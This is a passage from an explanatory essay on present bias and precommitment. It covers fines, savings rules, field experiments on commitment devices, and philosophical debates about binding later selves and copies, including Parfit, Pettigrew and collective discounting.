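| None | Takes the 100 | 50 | 100 |
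| 10 | Pays the fine and takes the 100 | 45 | 90 |
| 24 | Pays the fine and takes the 100 | 38 | 76 |
| 26 | Waits for the 150 | 75 | 75 |

A fine that is too small leaves both selves worse off than no fine. The day-0 self might set one if it knows it has present bias but underestimates how strong it is, which economists call partial naivety. If it expects its successor to have a $\beta$ of 0.6, it will think that a fine of 11 is enough. The day-1 self then pays the 11, leaving the day-0 self with 44.5 by its own standards. A completely naive agent would have set no fine and got 50.

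An unavoidable charge may also help the agent. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives the example of a sophisticated agent that values every later payoff at one eighth of its size and has three days to complete a task. In rescaled numbers, completing the task pays 120 on a good day and 20 on a bad one, and each day has a 3/4 chance of being good. The agent completes the task on the first day even if the day is bad, because the average of 95 it could expect tomorrow is worth about 12 to it today, less than the 20 it can get now. Its average payoff is therefore 95.

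Suppose the agent must pay a tax of 10 on the day it completes the task. Completing it on a bad day then yields only 10, while waiting is worth at least 10.6, so on the first two days the agent completes the task only if the day is good. Its average payoff after tax rises to about 108. The tax works because the agent counts it in full if it completes the task today, but at one eighth if it waits.

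*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) finds that sophisticated agents pursuing a distant reward can do exponentially badly in the worst case, but that a small change to their options at the start makes the worst case much milder.

### Buying a release

A fine large enough to deter the day-1 self may still fail if the person who collects it will bargain. Suppose a friend will receive 40 if the day-1 self takes the 100. The day-1 self would rather wait than pay 40, but then the friend would get nothing. Both do better if the friend accepts 15 instead, since the day-1 self prefers keeping 85 to waiting. The day-0 self values this outcome at 42.5, so it would have been better off without the bond.

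The day-0 self can't object on day 1 because its turn is over, so it has to choose someone who will have their own reasons to refuse. Sending the fine to a charity removes the friend's motive to settle for less, though the friend might still let the day-1 self off out of sympathy. A bank with many such customers may be stricter, because nobody will pay for a commitment that the bank is known to waive. The agent could also require the friend to forfeit more than 25 for releasing it early, but then it needs another person to enforce that penalty, and the day-1 self can try to bargain with that person too.

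### Leaving some choices open

An agent could make sure the fine is large enough by choosing an enormous one, since it never has to pay a fine that deters it. But the day-1 self may have a good reason to take the 100, such as a hospital bill. If other people could verify the reason, the contract could make an exception for it. The difficult cases are those where only the later self knows how much it needs the money.

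Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyse this problem for someone who divides a sum between spending $c$ on day 1 and $k$ on day 2. On day 1 the person learns how great their need is, a number $\theta$ that averages 1. The day-0 self wants to maximise $\theta U(c) + W(k)$, where $U$ and $W$ are the utilities of spending on the two days, but the day-1 self will maximise $\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$, with $\beta < 1$. Although both selves want to spend more on day 1 when the need is greater, the day-1 self always wants to spend more than the day-0 self would like. The day-0 self must decide which combinations of $c$ and $k$ to leave available.

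The earlier self would leave the later self only one option if it knew the later self's need to spend, $\theta$, in advance, and every option if the later self had no present bias. Amador and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how likely different needs are, the best rule when $\theta$ is uncertain and the later self is present-biased is to require a minimum level of savings and allow any choice above it.

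For example, suppose the person has 100, utility is logarithmic on both days, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The day-0 self would like to save $100/(1+\theta)$ for day 2, but the day-1 self will save only $100\beta/(\theta+\beta)$ if left free. Let $\theta_p$ be the greatest need at which the day-1 self still gets to save the amount it prefers. The best minimum satisfies

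$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p].$$

The left side is the weight a day-1 self with need $\theta_p$ gives to spending on day 1 rather than later. The right side is the weight the day-0 self would give it, averaged over all needs of at least $\theta_p$. The rule sets the same savings for all those needs, so the amount has to suit them on average. If $\beta$ is 0.8, then $\theta_p$ is 1, because needs above 1 average 1.25, which equals 1/0.8.

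| $\beta$ | Needs that leave the day-1 self free | Minimum savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Up to 1.23 | 42.3 |
| 0.8 | Up to 1 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | None | 50 |

Amador and colleagues prove more generally that stronger present bias calls for a higher minimum. But the minimum can force the day-1 self to save more than the day-0 self wants. With $\beta$ at 0.8, a day-1 self with the greatest possible need, 1.5, would save only 34.8 if left free. The day-0 self would want it to save 40, but the rule makes it save 44.4. The day-0 self accepts this because it can't distinguish a real emergency from an ordinary wish to spend. When the need is above 1.2, the day-1 self wants to spend more than even a need of 1.5 would justify.

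This rule is best as long as greater needs don't become rarer too quickly up to $\theta_p$. When $\beta$ is 0.8, the probability density can fall by at most about 6% for each 1% increase in need, and when $\beta$ is 0.5, by at most about 3%. If it falls faster, the day-0 self can do better by also removing some options in the middle. Some day-1 selves will then save more than they wanted and others less, but if lower needs are much more common, most will save more.

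Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the original paper's other results. It shows that the best rule can involve destroying money, as a fine that nobody receives would, even for selves with the greatest need. So the original paper was wrong to claim that the best rule always includes a simple minimum.

If a simple minimum is best, the agent can impose it by locking that amount in an account until day 2. The argument extends to several periods if needs are independent across periods. Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for a government with present bias when economic shocks persist from one period to the next.

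All this assumes that the earlier self knows how likely each need is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers someone who must delegate a decision to a biased agent and knows which situations are possible but not how likely each one is. Without randomization, the choice is essentially between giving the agent full discretion and giving none. A rule that sometimes grants discretion at random does better because it hedges against the possible situations.

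### What people do with commitment devices

Several field experiments have tested whether people want such devices and whether the devices change what they do. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a random 710 of them a locked savings account. It paid no extra interest, and clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those 710, 202 (28%) opened one. The researchers encouraged another group to save in ordinary accounts and left a third group alone.

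After a year, average bank savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people who got the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the group left alone. That difference was about 81% of initial savings. The estimate is imprecise, and the average advantage over the encouraged group could be due to chance. But people who got the offer were about 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all than the group left alone, and about 6 points more likely than the encouraged group.

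The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client had documents to prove it. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions. Clients saving towards an amount could also get around the restriction by borrowing the rest for five minutes and then withdrawing everything. This would have cost very little, yet Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did it.

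Perhaps few clients were trying to get out of the commitment. When 110 of the accounts reached their chosen date, the clients left the money in all but one. The lock couldn't make people add money, though, and about half the accounts never received more than the opening deposit.

Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open a commitment savings account. This fits the theory, but there was no clear effect among men. Some clients may have wanted protection from relatives rather than from themselves. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, the offer of an account led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

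Fewer people accepted a stricter device. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the effect lasted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

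Even so, 66% of the people who accepted failed to quit, according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. It adds that frequent visits from deposit collectors may explain some of the effect. Giné and colleagues disclose that two of them had ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

The clearest sign of present bias comes from a year-long experiment at an Indian data-entry firm, described in *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015). According to J-PAL, the firm paid the 102 employees in the trial for each field they entered correctly, but they could instead choose a contract that paid the usual rate if they met a daily target and half the rate if they missed it. This contract could never pay more for the same work, but the workers chose it 36% of the time. Kaur and colleagues found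 that using it raised output as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have.

The researchers also randomised which day of the week the workers were paid. Output rose as payday approached, although the pay rate stayed the same. This effect and the effect of the contracts were strongly correlated, as one would expect if present bias caused both.

People don't always choose commitment devices that suit them. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports an experiment with 913 low-income Filipinos in which a randomly chosen group could open an account requiring regular deposits. Those who opened one chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients broke their plans and lost money. John suggests that many of them had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. The partly naive agent makes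 the same mistake when it sets a fine of 11 instead of one above 25.

Accepting a contract does not prove that people understand their own present bias, either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people both contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Someone who just wants help overcoming a reluctance to exercise has no use for a contract that discourages it, so many of these people were probably confused or reluctant to refuse an offer. The contracts increased exercise among the 1,248 participants, but demand for them had little connection with measures of time inconsistency.

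Telling people about time inconsistency made them less interested in the contracts. This is consistent with the theory, since someone who realises that a penalty is too weak to work has a good reason to decline it. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off, and that paying them for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

Together, these experiments show that some people will accept restrictions on their later selves and that these restrictions can change their behavior. The experiments are weaker evidence that people know which restrictions they need. Higher savings and output don't by themselves show that participants were better off.

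### Binding copies

Each person in these experiments had one memory and one bank account, and whoever broke a contract bore the penalty. Copies might not share a memory or a bank account, and the copy that breaks a contract might not bear the penalty. When the egoist is copied, the copy with the choice gains 1 by taking its own pleasure rather than giving the other copy 2, so to deter this, the original needs to arrange a penalty of more than 1 for that copy.

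If the penalty comes out of an account the two copies share equally, a selfish copy will count only its own half, so the penalty has to exceed 2. A shared reputation has the same weakness, because the copy that breaks a promise suffers only part of the damage. The experiments don't test this, because people can't usually pass half the penalty for breaking a contract to someone whose losses they ignore.

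Before the copying, the original can bind both copies by itself, as long as the bond applies to each of them, but afterward each copy can bind only itself unless the other agrees. Armstrong imagines a brand that would force anyone who took it to cooperate with everyone else who had it. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to take the brand once the other agent existed, because taking it wouldn't cause the other to cooperate. But if the two agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want both of them to have the brand.

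The copies may still agree if they don't yet know which of them will choose. Suppose each thinks it has a 1/2 chance of being the one who chooses, and each can sign a bond to give the 2 if it is.

| | The other copy signs | The other copy doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| This copy signs | 1 | 0 |
| This copy doesn't sign | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The numbers are the average pleasure this copy can expect. Both copies do better if both sign than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other signs. They can solve this with a contract that takes effect only if both sign it. Exact copies that treat their decisions as linked don't need that condition, since they expect to make the same choice. Once the copies know which of them has the choice, that one will refuse to sign, because the other has nothing to offer in return.

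Forgetting defeats any precommitment that relies on memory. If Sleeping Beauty makes a promise or resolution on Monday and a drug then erases her memory of it, it won't bind her on Tuesday. A forgotten fine won't deter her either, unless someone reminds her of it before she chooses. A lock or a change of goals could still work, provided the drug leaves it in place.

Copies have one advantage over successive selves in renegotiation. The original can give the copy without the choice the sole right to release the other from the bond. The copy with the choice would pay at most 1 to be released, but the other would lose 2 by agreeing, so no payment would benefit both. The day-0 self can't protect its bond this way, because it isn't there to refuse when the day-1 self asks for the 100.

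## Whose goals should prevail

A bond that makes the day-1 self wait for the 150 gives the day-0 self what it wants but leaves the day-1 self 25 worse off. The day-0 self can impose the bond because it acts first, but acting first doesn't obviously entitle it to decide for both.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Hedden's nobleman, who gave half his inheritance to each of two opposed causes, comes from a case of Parfit's about a promise. As Pettigrew (2018) retells it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pyotr, a young Russian count and socialist, will one day inherit vast estates. He signs a document that, when his father dies, will transfer the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can void the document, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, after Pyotr has lost his ideals, his father dies and Pyotr asks Anna to void the document.

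Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one Anna made her promise to, so he cannot release her from it.

But this explanation also weakens the younger man's claim. If the older Pyotr is a different person, the younger one signed away an estate that somebody else was going to inherit. Anna's promise to the younger man doesn't oblige her to carry out his wishes if he had no authority over the estate, just as promising a friend to give away a neighbour's car creates no duty to do it.

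Suppose instead that the young Pyotr is a loyal landowner who makes Anna promise never to let him give the estate away, and he later becomes a socialist. Fewer people would probably want her to hold him to that promise. If so, part of the original verdict comes from sympathy with the peasants, and the order of the two selves matters less than it seemed to. That doesn't help an agent choose between the 100 and the 150, because neither self has the nobler cause in that case.

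### Ulysses contracts

In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to carry out their present instructions later, even if the person objects then. Andreou calls it a particularly controversial form of precommitment that mostly comes up in discussions of mental illness. For example, someone who has had several manic episodes might ask their doctors, while well, to treat them during the next one even if they refuse treatment.

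The earlier self has a better case here than the young Pyotr did. After an episode ends, the person may well agree with the self who signed the contract, and both have to live with any debts and broken friendships the episode leaves behind. The illness may also distort beliefs as well as goals. If someone spends their savings because they are convinced that the money can't run out, the earlier self is guarding against a false belief rather than imposing a different taste. It would still want the contract enforced if it knew everything the later self really knows.

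On the other side, the later self is the one who undergoes the treatment, perhaps by force. It may also have learned something the earlier self would have wanted to know, such as how badly a drug affected it last time. The earlier self may have signed to placate its relatives. Ulysses' crew could see when they were near the island, but somebody has to decide when an episode has begun, and it can be hard to tell an episode from ordinary anger or new love.

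Pettigrew's example of a woman called Deborah suggests that we should be cautious about settling the matter by whether the patient will be glad afterwards. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she had them instead of another. So the fact that she would be glad to have conceived now is no argument for doing it.

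A patient's gratitude for treatment could be similar, if the treatment helps produce the values that lead the patient to approve of it. On Pettigrew's view, we should compare how good the treated life would seem to the treated self with how good the untreated life would seem to the untreated self, and also consider what the person wants now. A contract that names particular symptoms and treatments, and lapses unless the person renews it, would address some of the other worries, but doctors would still be overruling someone who says no.

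### Changing what a later self will want

An agent that fixes its goals in advance avoids overruling anyone, because its later self will agree with it. A commenter on Christiano's essay about changing preferences thinks this makes matters worse, because if the later self is a distinct agent, locking in one's values looks like brainwashing someone else. The commenter adds that altruism usually means helping others get what they care about, and that agents cooperate better when they respect each other's preferences by default.

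Christiano largely agrees. He thinks a creature whose preferences change should respect its predecessors and successors much as it respects other agents, and perhaps slightly more because they resemble it. But he is unsure how much it owes possible successors whose existence depends on what it does. He is inclined to be generous about the kinds of value change that have happened over the past few thousand years, since he could have been in the place of people who lived then, and more cautious about new kinds. He makes an exception for transparent Newcomb, where he thinks an agent's present values are already a reasonable compromise among its possible later versions.

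The comparison with brainwashing fits some cases better than others. If the egoist fixes its goals before it is copied, no selfish copy ever exists to complain, and the act is more like bringing up a child with certain values. If it waits until the copies exist and then rewires the one with the choice, it changes somebody who already wants something else. In this respect a rope or a fine can be harsher than an early change of goals, because it leaves a later self in place whose wishes it frustrates. (Parents can also go too far, of course, so the comparison doesn't excuse every early change.)

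### Pettigrew's weighted average

An agent could instead give every self some say. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation whose selves take turns as chief executive. The self in charge relies on its own beliefs, but it chooses on behalf of the whole corporation, so it takes a weighted average of the utilities of its past, present and future selves. It picks the act $a$ with the highest value of

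$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a,s).$$

Here $P(s \,\|\, a)$ is the probability of state $s$ supposing the agent does $a$, $U_{s,i}$ is the utility function that the agent's self at time $i$ has in that state, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 in each state. A future self's preferences therefore count only in evaluating the state it would live in.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is deciding whether to train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She would rather do conservation work, which leaves more room for self-direction, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity more. Suppose that her past and present selves rate the police career at 2 and the conservation career at 6. As a conservation officer she would go on rating her career at 6, but as a police officer she would come to rate hers at 18. If she gives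 her future police self a weight of $\alpha$, she should join the police when

$$2(1-\alpha) + 18\alpha > 6,$$

which means that $\alpha$ is above 1/4.

The answer depends heavily on how much weight each self's values get. Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they make it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose someone rates the oppressive society they live in at 2. They could improve it enough for their past, present and future selves all to rate it at 6, or they could learn to approve of it as it is, so that their future self rates it at 18 while the other two still rate it at 2. Equal weights favor learning to approve, which averages about 7.3 rather than 6, and Pettigrew finds this kind of conclusion monstrous.

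Pettigrew suggests that the self making the decision should give more weight to selves with which it is more closely connected. Those selves might share its memories and beliefs, have made sacrifices that benefit it, or hold similar values about what is at stake. In one example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to send 10% of his pension to charity if he makes a binding choice now. Fernando wants to do this but expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, because the later self has different values and so gets less weight.

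One objection is that a later self with strong enough feelings would still outweigh Fernando. Pettigrew replies that the stronger its contrary feelings are, the further its values are from Fernando's and the less weight it gets. This reply works only if the weight falls quickly enough as the gap between their utilities grows. If the weight were inversely proportional to the square root of the gap, a later self with a gap 100 times as large would get a tenth of the weight but still have ten times the influence.

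The present self is also a party to the dispute it is judging. The young Pyotr would give the older one little weight for no longer sharing his ideals, and the older Pyotr could dismiss the younger one for not sharing his. Each of them can use the weights to choose when it is his turn, but Anna can't use them to decide which one to obey.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Averaging utilities makes sense only if they are on a common scale. A person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale, so a rating of 18 from the police self can't be compared with the present self's ratings until their scales are matched.

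A simple way to compare the selves' utilities is to give each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would then raise the utility of everything better, including a lemon ice cream. Another method, which he adapts from Jacob Ross's work on uncertainty between moral theories, is to look for two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. After joining the police, Aneri may say that chocolate and vanilla ice cream matter as much to her as ever. But she now eats them as a police officer, and she values that whole situation differently, so only the difference in value between the two flavours has stayed the same.

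That difference fixes the unit of the utility scale but not its zero point, which matters because Aneri's choice determines which future self will exist. If she gives the police self a weight of 0.2, the police career is worth 5.2 and she turns it down, because the alternative is worth 6. Adding 10 to all of that self's utilities doesn't change the differences between them, but it raises the career's value to 7.2, so she would choose it.

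Pettigrew suggests that a person may be able to compare a change in their values with a familiar difference between outcomes. For example, Aneri might judge that the increase in how much she values police work matches how strongly she used to prefer one job to another. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero. However, Aneri has to make them before she becomes the person she is trying to understand. L. A. Paul argues that people often can't empathise with their future selves this well, and Pettigrew admits that the cases where it is hardest are among those that trouble us most.

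Pettigrew's method doesn't make an agent dynamically consistent either, because each self gives itself extra weight when its turn comes to decide. He accepts that such an agent may pay in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* and pay again in the afternoon to swap it for *In the Heights*. An agent who preferred *In the Heights* all day would have saved the money. But if the ticket couldn't be swapped later, that preference would have led to the show that the actual morning self liked less. Since no fixed preference does better in every situation by the standards of both selves, Pettigrew doesn't think the change in preference is irrational.

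### Why a merged goal can still reverse

Agreeing on the weights once and never changing them does not ensure consistency when the goals discount the future at different rates, as Ann's and Bob's did. Suppose a patient party multiplies a payoff by 0.9 for each year of delay and an impatient one by 0.5. They share all payoffs and always weight their utilities equally. They must choose between a payoff of 10 in year 1 and one of 13.6 in year 2.

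| | Patient party | Impatient party | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in year 1, judged in year 0 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 13.6 in year 2, judged in year 0 | 11.02 | 3.40 | 7.21 |
| 10 in year 1, judged in year 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 13.6 in year 2, judged in year 1 | 12.24 | 6.80 | 9.52 |

In year 0 the mixture plans to wait, and in year 1 it takes the 10, although neither party has changed its mind.

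Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is general. They assume that the parties have at least part of their consumption in common, that their utility functions for consumption are well behaved, and that each party discounts at its own constant rate, with at least two rates differing. Under these assumptions, any collective utility function that ranks one stream of consumption above another whenever all the parties do is time-inconsistent, unless it is dictatorial, following one party alone. Jackson and Yariv also show that non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive decisions, so voting doesn't easily solve the problem.

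But the theorem relies on a strict definition of time consistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easily confused. Asking the agent three questions shows how they differ.

| | Year 0: 10 now or 13.6 in year 1? | Year 0: 10 in year 1 or 13.6 in year 2? | Year 1: 10 now or 13.6 in year 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient party alone | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Impatient party alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
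| Equal weights every year | 10 | 13.6 | 10 |
| Weights fixed from year 0 | 10 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

*Stationarity* requires the same answer to both year-0 questions, so that moving both payoffs a year further away makes no difference. *Time invariance* requires the same answer to "now or next year?" whichever year it is. *Time consistency*, which is dynamic consistency for choices of this kind, requires the same answer about years 1 and 2 whether the agent considers it in year 0 or year 1. Each property says that two of the three answers match, so any two properties imply the third. (To have a property fully, an agent must satisfy it for all payoffs and dates.)

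Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between a sum of money and a slightly different sum a week later. They answered both for that day and for a date four or five weeks ahead, then answered again when the date arrived. More than half were time-consistent, meaning that they kept their original choice for the later date. About a quarter of those were not stationary, meaning that they had first chosen differently for the two dates. About half of the inconsistent students were stationary, so present bias couldn't explain why their choices changed. Halevy suggests that some may not have foreseen how much they would need cash.

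### Weights fixed from one starting date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines stationarity with time invariance. A group with different discount rates can't be stationary without a dictator. It can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance. Let $w_i(0)$ be party $i$'s weight at the start and $\beta_i$ its yearly discount factor. The group is time-consistent if its weights in year $t$ are

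$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\beta_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\beta_j^{\,t}}.$$

In the example, weights of 1/2 each in year 0 become 0.45/0.70 and 0.25/0.70 in year 1, or about 0.643 for the patient party and 0.357 for the impatient one. Waiting for the 13.6 is then worth

$$13.6\,(0.643 \times 0.9 + 0.357 \times 0.5) \approx 10.30,$$

which is more than 10, so the reversal disappears. The price is that the patient party's share of the weight keeps growing. It is 76% in year 2, 95% in year 5 and over 99% in year 10.

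Millner and Heal argue that it can be fair for a planner to give an impatient person less weight as time passes. They describe identical twins who inherit money at 60, which a planner divides equally. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent much more of her share than patient Bertha. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and take some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. Most people would say that Ada has already had her share. Giving her less weight at 70 amounts to judging both lives from the date of the inheritance.

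This justification doesn't apply to the 10 and the 13.6. The impatient party got nothing in year 0, yet it loses influence in year 1. The only justification left is that in year 0 it cared little about year 1, and it may not accept that once year 1 arrives. A fairer bargain would have given it something at the start in exchange for waiting later.

Millner and Heal's other case is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. Citizens disagree about how much to leave to their descendants, and each generation decides afresh how much to extract. Millner and Heal find time invariance more realistic in this case, because the living have no particular reason to use the weights earlier generations would have chosen. If a later self is like Ada, it has to accept what it has already received, but if it is a separate person, as Hedden's view suggests, it is more like a new generation and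 can ask why year 0 should count as the start.

Evidence about real groups doesn't settle which is more common. Millner and Heal note that the people in Jackson and Yariv's experiments never revisited an earlier choice, so the results are strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about time consistency. They also cite Abi Adams and colleagues (2014), who found considerable support for the view that households act on weights that shift over time as the formula describes.

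### Counting copies

Copies raise a further problem because one party may be able to change how many parties there are. Suppose an agent has split into a copy that loves art and a copy that loves music, and 100 hours of work are divided between art and music in proportion to the number of copies that love each. Each gets 50 hours. If the music lover makes two more copies of itself, and making each one takes 5 of the hours, music gets three quarters of the remaining 90, or 67.5. If the art lover also makes two copies, only 80 hours remain, and each side gets 40.

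So weighting goals by the number of copies that hold them gives a copy a reason to duplicate itself, at least when its duplicates would share its goals. A selfish copy would gain nothing, because each duplicate would want the hours for itself.

The agent could prevent this race by fixing the weights before it divides, so that art and music get half each however many copies hold each goal. But this could be harsh if the copies have lives of their own. One art lover would have as much say as a thousand music lovers, and the thousand might have to share the same amount that the one gets alone. This is again the choice between total and average welfare. Someone would also have to fix the weights before the copying, which is impossible if the copies had no original.

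*Eigenism*, a 2026 preprint by Hendrycks, proposes weights that fall automatically as copies multiply. An agent adds up the wellbeing of everyone, weighted by how closely each is connected to the agent's own pattern of memories, values and other traits. Suppose the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, where piece $k$ contains an amount $h_k$ and $n_k$ individuals carry it. Those individuals split the credit for the piece equally. If $K_i$ is the set of pieces that individual $i$ carries, its connectedness is its share of the credit for the whole pattern:

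$$c_i = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i} h_k / n_k}{\sum_{k} h_k}.$$ A thousand identical copies therefore have a weight of 1/1,000 each, and making more of them gains nothing at that moment. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of them to closing browser tabs. Anyone who thinks that each copy's welfare matters separately will reject that comparison.

The proposal gives a neat answer for the egoist's copies at first. If nobody else shares any of their pattern, each copy has a weight of 1/2 immediately after the split. The copy with the choice values 1 unit for itself at 0.5 and 2 units for the other at 1, so it gives the 2, as the original wanted. But the copies then start to have different experiences. Suppose that a fraction $x$ of each copy's pattern is now its own and they share the rest. Each gives itself a weight of $(1+x)/2$ and the other a weight of $(1-x)/2$. It gives the 2 only if

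$$2 \times \frac{1-x}{2} > \frac{1+x}{2},$$

which means that $x$ is below 1/3. Once more than a third of its pattern is its own, it takes the 1.

The original would have wanted the 2 to go to the other copy even then, as long as both copies still had the original's whole pattern. So this agent isn't dynamically consistent either, unless it fixes the pattern before the split. Hendrycks says there may be better measures of connectedness, and nobody has yet tested this one. He predicts that highly capable artificial minds will come to care about connected wellbeing, but the formula doesn't support this prediction.
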